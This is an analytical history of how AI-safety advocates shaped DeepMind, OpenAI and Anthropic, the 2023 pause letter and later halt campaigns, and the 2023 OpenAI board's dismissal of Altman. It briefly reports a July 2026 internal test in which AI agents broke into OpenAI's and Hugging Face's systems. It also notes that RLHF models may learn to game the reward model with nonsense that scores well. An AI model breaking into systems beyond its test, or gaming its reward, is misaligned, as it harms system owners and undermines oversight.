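Altman had written to Musk weeks before the quarrel that many accounts treat as OpenAI's origin. At Musk's birthday party that July, Google's Larry Page defended a future of competing digital minds and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans, which may have hardened Musk's resolve. Altman and Musk both distrusted Google, and Musk also feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. DeepMind's founders believed that they were the right people to build AGI because they understood the danger, but OpenAI's founders, who understood it too, concluded that DeepMind should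 not be the first to build it.

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would publish most of its research and had $1 billion in commitments (OpenAI, 2015). The founders had planned to raise $100 million until Musk told them to name a bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the figures while fighting Musk's lawsuit.

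Open Philanthropy made its grant more than a year after OpenAI's launch, so the grant cannot explain why OpenAI was founded. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky would join its board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy proposed these terms after OpenAI asked about funding for safety research. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work it funded. It also correctly predicted that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years.

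The grant's disclosures show close personal ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was by then engaged to Daniela Amodei. The blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that it gave OpenAI a respected safety funder's endorsement as well as money. This kind of effect is real but nearly impossible to measure, because an engineer who was worried about AI might have joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy approved of it, or might have joined anyway.

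The grant made up about a fifth of what OpenAI's nonprofit raised, if OpenAI's totals include it. It may have mattered more in late 2017, when Musk withheld funding during a fight over control. But another donor covered salaries and operations, which suggests that OpenAI had other sources of money. By then its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year, far more than any charity would provide, and in 2019 Microsoft supplied the first billion.

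People on the funder's side have since argued that without the grant, OpenAI would have sought investors and created its for-profit arm sooner. If so, the grant briefly delayed OpenAI's commercialization. Critics answer that without the grant, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms or run fewer experiments, and so might have progressed more slowly. Either effect was probably small. The board seat had larger consequences because it later went to Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

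### Anthropic

Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues reported that Amodei and others asked the board to remove Altman and left when it refused. At least eleven OpenAI employees joined the new company, Anthropic, in 2021.

| Round | Raised | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
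| Series A, May 2021 | $124M | Jaan Tallinn | $461M |
| Series B, 2022 | $580M | Sam Bankman-Fried | $3B |
| Series C, 2023 | $450M | Spark Capital | $4.5B |

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round on 28 May. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, took part, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor in its $580 million second round but did not say how much he invested. Landau-Taylor estimates that Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, put in $500 million. FTX's shares carried no voting rights, and its bankruptcy estate later sold them. The valuations come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*.

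Tallinn had met Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute. Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* noted reports in 2026 that Hassabis, a rival, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic even as he invested in it. He liked having a company focused on safety, but told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. By 2023 he had decided that "Plan A failed". He has since defended the investment on narrower grounds, writing that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, that Anthropic would otherwise have taken the money from venture capitalists, and that his own profits pay for safety work.

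His first point is persuasive for 2021, when the sum was modest and Schmidt was willing to contribute, but less so for 2022. Spark, the first venture capital firm to lead a round, did so a year later at the urging of one partner, while several other firms were more interested in OpenAI. Anthropic had about 40 employees and no product on sale in 2022, and it might not have found $580 million elsewhere. In that case, Bankman-Fried's money let it train large models sooner than it otherwise could have.

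The two early rounds total $704 million, or 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That percentage understates their importance, because later investors were buying into a company that the early money had kept in business.

### How safety research helped to make chatbots a product

Investors were only part of the contribution. Safety researchers also helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use to train almost every chatbot. They wanted it because nobody can write down a complete rule for what people want, and a powerful machine that follows an incomplete rule may do something terrible. People can, however, recognise a better answer when they see one. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes the core of the method, which is to build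 a model of human preferences and use it to train the AI. In more detail:

1. Engineers train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. If someone types a question, the base model may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.
2. Workers read pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score. If two scores differ by *d*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.
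4. The base model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the base model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which would otherwise learn to write nonsense that happens to score well.

The resulting model answers the question and, if the workers preferred refusals, is more likely to refuse a dangerous request. The same training therefore makes a model safer and much easier to sell.

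According to iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*, Anthropic's prospectus credits the method to Amodei and Tom Brown, another co-founder, and describes it as central to turning language models into assistants. The prospectus is the company's account of its own founders, and others, including Christiano, developed the method with them. In 2022 Anthropic also released a dataset to help other laboratories train models on human preferences.

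OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than two years after GPT-3. A year later, 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The gap suggests a powerful base model was not enough to create a mass market. It does not show that training on human feedback made the difference, because ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and a simple chat window, and it was free. Any company trying to sell a chatbot would also have had a strong motive to make it follow instructions, so safety researchers probably brought the method forward by a year or two at most.

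Their work on making models larger may have mattered more. Anthropic's first announcement lists GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier research. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, and they gave investors a reason to pay for both.

### The charge of acceleration

Landau-Taylor cites these events and asks who has accelerated AI more than the people who wanted to slow it. He also accuses leaders of effective altruism of inviting the heads of AI laboratories, from 2015, to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences, and writes that this supplied a substantial fraction of the laboratories' best researchers. Prominent safety advocates began to criticise the laboratories publicly only in 2022.

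He also argues that they had fair warning. In 2013 he asked leading rationalists, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether publicity about AI risk might inspire people to build AI faster. He says they knew the argument and agreed it was plausible, but showed little interest in it. This is one man's memory of private conversations, but Tallinn's remark about proliferation supports it by showing that at least one major investor saw the risk and invested anyway.

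In 2010 almost nobody with money was trying to build AGI, though the usual reply is that others would have built the laboratories anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two students showed how well a neural network could recognise objects, and then auctioned themselves. Baidu, Google and Microsoft bid, and Google won at $44 million, Metz and colleagues found. By the end of that year Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind. These companies did not need Yudkowsky to persuade them that AI was valuable, but their wanting AI researchers does not show that they were trying to build AGI.

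A second reply is that safety-minded founders did speed up AI development somewhat, but also changed how companies build AI. DeepMind's terms of sale and Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude, are evidence for this. Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. However, DeepMind's terms did not last under Google's ownership, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic waited.

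The third reply is that only people at the frontier get listened to. Open Philanthropy used this argument to justify its grant, and Anthropic has added that safety research requires access to the most advanced models. Both may be true, but a company has to build better models every year to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to rivals without it.

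### The race to the top

Dario Amodei combines the second and third replies in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses the phrase to mean that a company can make careful practices attractive enough for competitors to copy. The company publishes safety methods that others can use and risk analyses that inform the public, and its reputation for care attracts scarce researchers. He denies that the phrase means building safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

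For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The mechanism is plausible because laboratories compete fiercely for a small number of people. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and a rival can show interest without changing its decisions. A copied practice can also lapse. In 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its scaling policy, its best-known example to the industry.

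Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. He notes that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others for the better, though less strongly. This weakens the case for leading, because a company that cares about pace should accept second place if it offers most of the influence. Nobody has measured how much influence a company would lose by not leading.

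### What would have happened otherwise

If nobody had worried about AI risk before 2020, Hinton's group would still have had its breakthrough, and the large technology companies would still have paid for researchers. In 2017, Google's staff would probably still have published the network design that today's chatbots use. Chips would have improved on much the same schedule. Most of the investors' money was also replaceable, except possibly Thiel's in 2010 and Bankman-Fried's in 2022.

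The founders' sense of mission was harder to replace. Hassabis's warning brought Musk into AI, and Musk's fear of Google and DeepMind helped to create OpenAI. OpenAI then spent heavily on language models and released one to the public, and Google rushed to release its own chatbot in response. Without these events, Google might have kept its chatbots unreleased for another year or two, and investors might have taken longer to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

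A reasonable range for the acceleration is a few months to about three years, with one year as a rough central guess. One year is enough for a tenfold difference in time horizon at the late-2026 rate.

Some effects slowed AI development. Anthropic delayed Claude's release, and its founding took experienced people out of OpenAI. Several laboratories training similar models also duplicate work that a single dominant company would have done only once. Together, these effects probably delayed progress by a few months at most, because competitors did not wait and rivalry brought in more money than duplication wasted.

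Nobody can know whether Musk would have started an AI laboratory anyway, out of ambition or to help Tesla's cars, or whether another company would have released something like ChatGPT in 2023. How much safety advocates accelerated AI also depends on who counts as one. Musk and Altman both spoke of AI as a danger to humanity, but neither was following the movement's advice. If they are excluded, safety advocates are responsible for much less of the acceleration, though Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel still counts.

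| | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the advocates get the decision they wanted? | Yes on funding, but they lost control after the sale | Yes: a new laboratory, then a board seat | Yes: a company under founders they trusted |
| Would it have happened without them? | Perhaps, but later | Probably not in 2015, though it would have survived without the grant | Probably, with more venture capital and a slower start |
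| Did it change the speed of development? | Probably, partly by provoking OpenAI | Very likely | Probably |
| In which direction? | Faster | Faster | Faster on balance, despite the delay to Claude |

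## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and later campaigns for a halt

Until 2023, safety advocates mostly tried to influence AI companies as investors, employees or advisers, and few asked the public to help slow those companies down. The first large appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

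### The demand and the signers

The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

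There was no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, so that a rule could forbid runs above some threshold. During a pause, companies whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until they matched it, and OpenAI would have lost much of its lead.

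If every company had stopped for six months and never caught up, the best models' time horizon would be about 31% of its current length, assuming the late-2026 rate of growth. The lasting loss would have been smaller, because the institute wanted to stop only the largest training runs, not other research.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's staff had drafted it in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Someone maliciously added false names in the first days, and the institute then tightened its checks. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported over 50,000 within two months, which may include unverified names.

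Struckman and Kupiec, writing for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people, most of them early signers, and heard back from 37. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Most of those who replied wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small, and by the time of the interviews the signers could see that no company was pausing, which may have affected how they remembered their hopes.

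### What the companies did

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not agree to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Six months later, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a firing gun. OpenAI had pushed ahead with newer models, Meta had shifted resources into AI, and Amazon had announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, more than five times what Anthropic had raised in its first two funding rounds.

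Musk founded his own AI company, X.AI, on 9 March 2023, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023), and had reportedly bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter. Since he had no model close to GPT-4, the pause would have stopped OpenAI while leaving him free to catch up. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked him whether he had disclosed the new venture when he signed the letter, according to Delouya, Gold and Maruf's *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (2026). One signer's interests are weak evidence of the motives of thousands of others, though he was the most famous of them.

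### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. They could probably sign this statement because it did not commit them to any action.

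The center wanted to make it easier for people to voice such fears and to show how many experts shared them. That could affect the pace of AI development even without a demand, because in Grace's game a worried player holds back only if the rival seems worried too.

Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, objected to both documents. Joanna Bryson, one of the critics in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of extinction served the industry by distracting from harms that had already happened. The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about both and had supported laws against present harms.

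### Protests, a book and a call for prohibition

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, held street protests to demand a pause. In May 2024 about 20 people gathered outside a British ministry as part of a protest in 14 cities, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that a march there in February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported that one on 21 November drew roughly 1,000.

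These are small crowds for London, and not everyone in them feared extinction. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and many marchers had come to defend artists' work or to oppose data centres. The November march followed an incident in July in which AI agents in an internal test broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, as Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* noted. Such incidents may have contributed as much to the growth in turnout as the organisers did.

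Some protesters' demands are more detailed than those in the 2023 letter. Michael Trazzi led more than 200 people past AI companies' offices in San Francisco in July 2026. His group wants an international agreement that includes China to stop the training of more capable models while existing ones stay in use, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*.

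Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. People who choose to attend such an event are already unusually worried, and a survey on the day cannot show whether the change lasted.

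On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more than it had in 2023. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely. The statement began with more than 700 signers, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute reported almost 65,000 soon afterwards. The statement's own site shows 71,390, but the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015.

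The later demand is stronger but less definite. An inspector could have checked whether a training run used more computation than GPT-4's, but a company can always say that its next model will not be superintelligent. Russell, who signed both, said the later statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reported that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because some of the other 95% may have been unsure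 or wanted only light rules.

### Why many effective altruists kept away

Many effective altruists stayed out of these campaigns, and some who joined felt that their colleagues saw them as fringe. Alexander and Shah had already argued that pressure would fall on the most careful companies. Alexander and Byrnes had argued that it would make enemies of people whose help safety researchers needed. People who hoped to advise ministers or companies also feared losing credibility. Others believed that researchers needed better models to study, or expected AI to cure so many diseases that any delay would mean more deaths.

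Coefficient Giving, the main funder, favoured research and measurement, whereas Tallinn supported the 2023 letter.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had hurt their standing with the developers they needed to persuade. As a co-founder, he had a commercial reason to oppose a pause.

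Advocates of a pause answered that private lobbying needs public pressure behind it. They argued that scientists' warnings during the cold war led to a mass movement against nuclear weapons, which pushed governments to act. The comparison only partly supports their case, because the superpowers had thousands of warheads before they agreed to limit them. Advocates also pointed to polls in which most people worried about AI but few had heard much about it, which suggested that opinion could still change. They answered the objection about lost benefits by saying that cures would still be there in twenty years. PauseAI's leaders tried to protect their credibility by keeping to legal protests and ruling out sit-ins for now.

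Even some supporters of slowing AI development thought the 2023 demand was a poor one, because asking for a six-month pause would annoy developers and the pause would be too short to achieve much.

### Whether 2023 was too early

Dario Amodei now wants to slow AI down but has not changed his mind about the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more.

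His argument is strong for technical research. Suppose researchers learn most between the arrival of the first models worth studying and the arrival of the first ones too dangerous to build. A six-month pause during that period would lengthen it, while a pause beforehand would only delay its start and end equally.

The argument is weaker for work that needs time but not advanced models, such as passing laws and training inspectors. Much of what the institute wanted was work of this kind. The institute admitted that these measures would take longer than six months, but a head start in 2023 would still have been useful in 2026.

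### Failure or preparation

Nobody paused, so the letter failed in its main demand. Tegmark nevertheless called it a success because it had made the danger a mainstream subject, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Axios took a similar view, noting that in the following months voters told pollsters they were worried, the White House obtained safety commitments from technology executives, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules.

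ChatGPT had appeared four months before the letter and would have caused alarm by itself. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles using language associated with danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards, but this comparison cannot separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's. Extinction also did not come to dominate the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sampled coverage of AI risks and found existential risks in 6.7% of the North American coverage and 9.0% of the European coverage.

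Polls have the same weakness. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys from 2023 in which about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Without answers to the same questions from before the letter, these surveys can't show whether the campaign made the idea popular.

Better evidence of influence is that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in September 2023. AlgorithmWatch, which deplores this, adds that Commission documents from 2021 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. As a critic, AlgorithmWatch has no reason to give the campaigners undue credit, and repeated wording is easier to trace than a change of mood.

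Members of the US Congress later used similar language. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda described superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats, and Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many colleagues, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Mark Beall, the witness they were addressing, signed the 2025 statement. But AI had improved a great deal in the two years since the 2023 letter, and that may have alarmed the members more than any letter did.

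Discussion did not quickly lead to legislation. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a signer, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Amodei's essay is weak evidence that the letter helped bring about later action, because he attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the July 2026 incident, not to public campaigns.

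### The four questions

No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The advocates did get some of their secondary requests. In October 2023, for example, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government.

Governments would very likely have held hearings and written rules in 2023 without either letter, because ChatGPT had given them enough reason to. By making it respectable to mention extinction, the campaigners probably changed what officials talked about more than when they acted. The effect on the rules also depended on the advisers and staff who drafted them.

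There is no sign that the campaigns changed the speed of development. Peter Reiner, a signer who teaches psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec he thought companies had slowed down, but said this was impossible to know.

It is unclear whether the letter slowed AI development or sped it up, if it had any effect. It may have given cautious managers an excuse to wait, or, as critics who accused the signers of hype might suspect, it may have persuaded investors that the technology was powerful enough to be worth buying. Either effect probably shifted development by a few weeks at most, because competition and ChatGPT's success gave companies much stronger reasons to hurry.

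## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Eight months after the pause letter, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's head, Sam Altman. The directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had the legal power to replace him without any company's consent. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

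### A board without shareholders

OpenAI's directors answered to no shareholders, whereas an ordinary company's shareholders elect its directors and can vote them out. A nonprofit has no owners, the law professor David Schizer told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital, the nonprofit kept control of it. Most of the nonprofit's directors were independent and held no shares in the company. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

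| Director | Position in 2023 | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant came with a board seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Served as a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder | None known, though he helped to lead its research on controlling superintelligence |
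| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the question-and-answer site Quora | None known |

The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The dismissal needed four of the six votes, so any one of the remaining directors could have blocked it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

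The board was also divided over who should fill its empty seats. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, found in unsealed court papers that the board had considered four AI safety researchers, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup experience. Toner testified that Altman had contributed to a deadlock. Whoever filled the seats would probably have controlled the board, which may have encouraged the four directors who dismissed Altman to act while they had the votes.

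### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision on OpenAI's website on Friday and gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit.

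OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission, a view he disagreed with.

That weekend the directors also spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge, but the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive of the merger than he was, Toner most of all. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied that she had arranged the call and that the others supported a merger. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reported that she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" in her testimony.

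By Sunday the directors were discussing Altman's return, but that night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and said they stood by their decision. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. Murati signed first, although she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

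On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, as Fortune (2023) reported when the change became official. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after an outside review that Taylor and Summers oversaw.

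### Whether speed was a reason

The available evidence indicates that the pace of development was not a reason for the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

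OpenAI released only that summary, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The two directors who commissioned the review had gained their seats through the settlement. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk, was concerned that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

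Testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports WilmerHale's finding about pace but complicates its finding about safety. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo to the other three directors who voted to remove Altman, accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner also described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and said there was "no one single cause" for his removal, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter.

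A lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that all of them had contributed:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4.
- He did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell them in advance about ChatGPT's release.
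- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
- He claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model called GPT-4 Turbo from safety review.

Four of the six involve safety, but the directors mostly objected that Altman had misled them or withheld information from them. They could believe that he was dishonest about safety checks without believing that any particular product was dangerous, so WilmerHale and McCauley may both be right. No director has said publicly that the dismissal was meant to delay training the next model.

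Of the board members, Toner came closest to expressing concern about the pace of AI development. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared ChatGPT's launch unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. The paper became part of the dispute because Altman wanted her removed from the board over it, and at one point even Sutskever supported this.

Some of the evidence against Altman was second-hand. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati testified Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. But Sutskever relied on Murati for most of his memo and did not check her stories with the other people involved. He later admitted that he hadn't really known whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the review. Murati called her concerns "completely management related". Altman told the court that he was honest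 and trustworthy.

The complaints that started the process of dismissing Altman came from two executives with no known ties to effective altruism. The popular theory that effective altruists fired him to slow AI down therefore has little support.

### What the directors could not keep

The directors controlled the legal entity called OpenAI, but the people, computers and money that made it valuable could go elsewhere. In 2023 Nadella said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial he explained that "below" meant computing power, "around" meant the interface customers use to reach the models, and "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft also had rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of AGI.

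Microsoft lacked only the staff to continue OpenAI's work. OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Even the higher figure was about 1% of Microsoft's market value at the time. If the directors had held out, most of OpenAI's researchers could have resumed the same work at Microsoft after weeks or months of disruption, leaving the nonprofit with its name and very few employees.

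Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. As in Grace's game, the best choice depended on what others would do. Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, even someone who shared the directors' worries had a reason to want Altman back.

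### Whether better preparation would have won

Others blame the defeat on the directors' own mistakes. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion but in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

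The directors' worst mistake was probably appointing Murati without making sure she would defend the decision. She testified that Altman created chaos but that she wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors to justify the decision more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner faulted Murati for never telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

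The directors had some reason for secrecy before the vote. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and consulting Microsoft might have alerted him. That does not explain why the directors told employees so little afterwards, when Altman already knew.

The directors might well have kept Altman out if Murati had openly supported them and they had explained his dismissal in detail on the first day. Companies can survive losing a founder. Slowing OpenAI down would have been much harder, because better preparation would not have committed the staff or Microsoft to a slower plan. Any successor would have needed the same researchers and investors, and they could have left a cautious chief executive as easily as they threatened to leave Shear.

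### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees and safety advocates urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October 2025 it removed the cap on investors' profits and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission.

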